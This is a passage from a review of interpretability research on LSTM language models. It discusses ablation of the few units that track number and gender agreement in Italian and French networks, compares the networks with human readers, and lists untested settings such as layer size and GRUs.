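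The argument also depends on a long-range unit holding only one noun's number at a time, which is not true of every LSTM. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained networks on an artificial language with much deeper nesting than ordinary text. In one of their LSTMs, unit 23 carried the numbers of several nouns at once, and removing it brought accuracy close to or below chance on several verbs with singular subjects. The Italian bottleneck therefore depends on what its units learned to encode as well as on how few they are. Even so, none of the six network types, including a GRU, reliably handled nesting deeper than in its training data.

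Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues then gave the same four sentence types to 61 Italian speakers. The sentences appeared one word every half second, and participants had to detect violations, including verbs with the wrong number. Like the network, the participants made few errors on successive sentences. When the two subjects in a nested sentence differed in number, errors increased more on the inner verb than on the outer one (p = 0.02 for short nested sentences and 0.008 for long ones).

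People resembled the network less on the inner verb of long nested sentences, where the network's failure was most striking. They stayed slightly above chance (p = 0.028), and lengthening the inner phrase did not significantly increase the effect of conflicting subjects. The measures also differed, since people were scored on the violations they missed and the network on its prediction of the next word. Researchers disagree about how well people handle such sentences. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a later study by Lampinen found people near chance on their first few difficult ones, even after training. These results make a shared limit on memory plausible, but they provide little evidence on whether people have anything like a long-range unit.

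### Grammatical gender in eight French networks

Grammatical gender is a second feature to search for. In the Italian networks, zeroing three units lowered accuracy on gender agreement to nearly chance when the second noun differed in gender from the subject (56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones). Accuracy did not fall below chance for either gender, so there was no sign that the networks defaulted to one of them.

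Sukumaran and colleagues trained eight French LSTMs, each with two layers of 650 units. Five had separate input and output word vectors ("untied"), and three used the same vectors for both ("tied"). The test phrases required an adjective or participle to match its noun, as in "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where "robe" is feminine and "sac" is masculine.

They found one to five units per network whose removal significantly disrupted agreement. In some constructions with an interfering noun, accuracy dropped by more than 40%. The number of units counted as critical depends on the cutoff, here a z-score below −3, but chance alone would not produce drops of that size.

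The division of labour varied from run to run. The table shows five of the eight networks:

| Network | Singular nouns | Plural nouns | Both | Long distances and attractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, seed 528 | – | 870 | 1098 | 958 |
| Untied, seed 1571 | 914 | 1013 | – | – |
| Untied, seed 220 | – | – | 937 | – |
| Tied, seed 528 | – | – | 1174 | – |
| Tied, seed 73 | 764 | 768 | – | – |

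Even the two networks that share seed 528 have different units with different roles. But every network has only a few such units, all in the second layer, like units 776 and 988 in English and unit 815 in Italian. The method may partly explain why they are all in that layer. The second layer feeds the output directly, and ablating one unit at a time could miss a first-layer unit if other units can take over its role.

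Ablation harmed feminine agreement much more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues connect this with the defaults that Jumelet's group described, and also suggest that the network may store masculine gender redundantly. If many units store "masculine", removing them as a group should harm masculine agreement, but if the network stores nothing for masculine and falls back on its constant terms, no such group exists.

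Jumelet and colleagues found a masculine default in English too, in the choice between "he" and "she". "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she", whereas singular verbs, also the default, were rarer than plural ones. Frequency in the training text therefore doesn't predict which value becomes the default.

### Settings that remain untested

The Italian and French networks all have two layers of 650 LSTM units and learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The 20 Italian runs differ only in their starting weights, while the French runs also differ in whether they tie their input and output word vectors. The English study reports in a footnote that its key findings held with other starting weights and other settings, but it gives no figures. These results therefore support a claim about one kind of network more than about LSTMs in general.

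Layer size is an obvious thing to vary. A layer of 100 units might have to store grammatical number in units that also do other work, while a layer of 2,000 could have more backups, so that zeroing three units might have no effect. The amount of dropout matters for the same reason. Unit 23 in the artificial language suggests that the training text may matter too. The useful figure for each setting is how many units must be zeroed before accuracy falls to chance, measured over several runs.

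The evidence has a larger gap for GRUs. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues tested a GRU's accuracy on nested agreement but ablated individual units only in an LSTM. Their LSTM results may not carry over, because a GRU has no output gate. An LSTM unit can store the subject's number in its cell and keep its output gate closed until the verb is due. If a GRU unit stored "plural" as a large value and had large weights to plural verbs, it would raise the scores of those verbs at every word between the subject and the verb. A trained GRU might avoid this by storing the number in one set of units and copying it to another just before the verb, as Lee's decoder does with its requested words. A search for a single unit that both stores the number and selects the verb would then fail, even if each step depended on only a few units.
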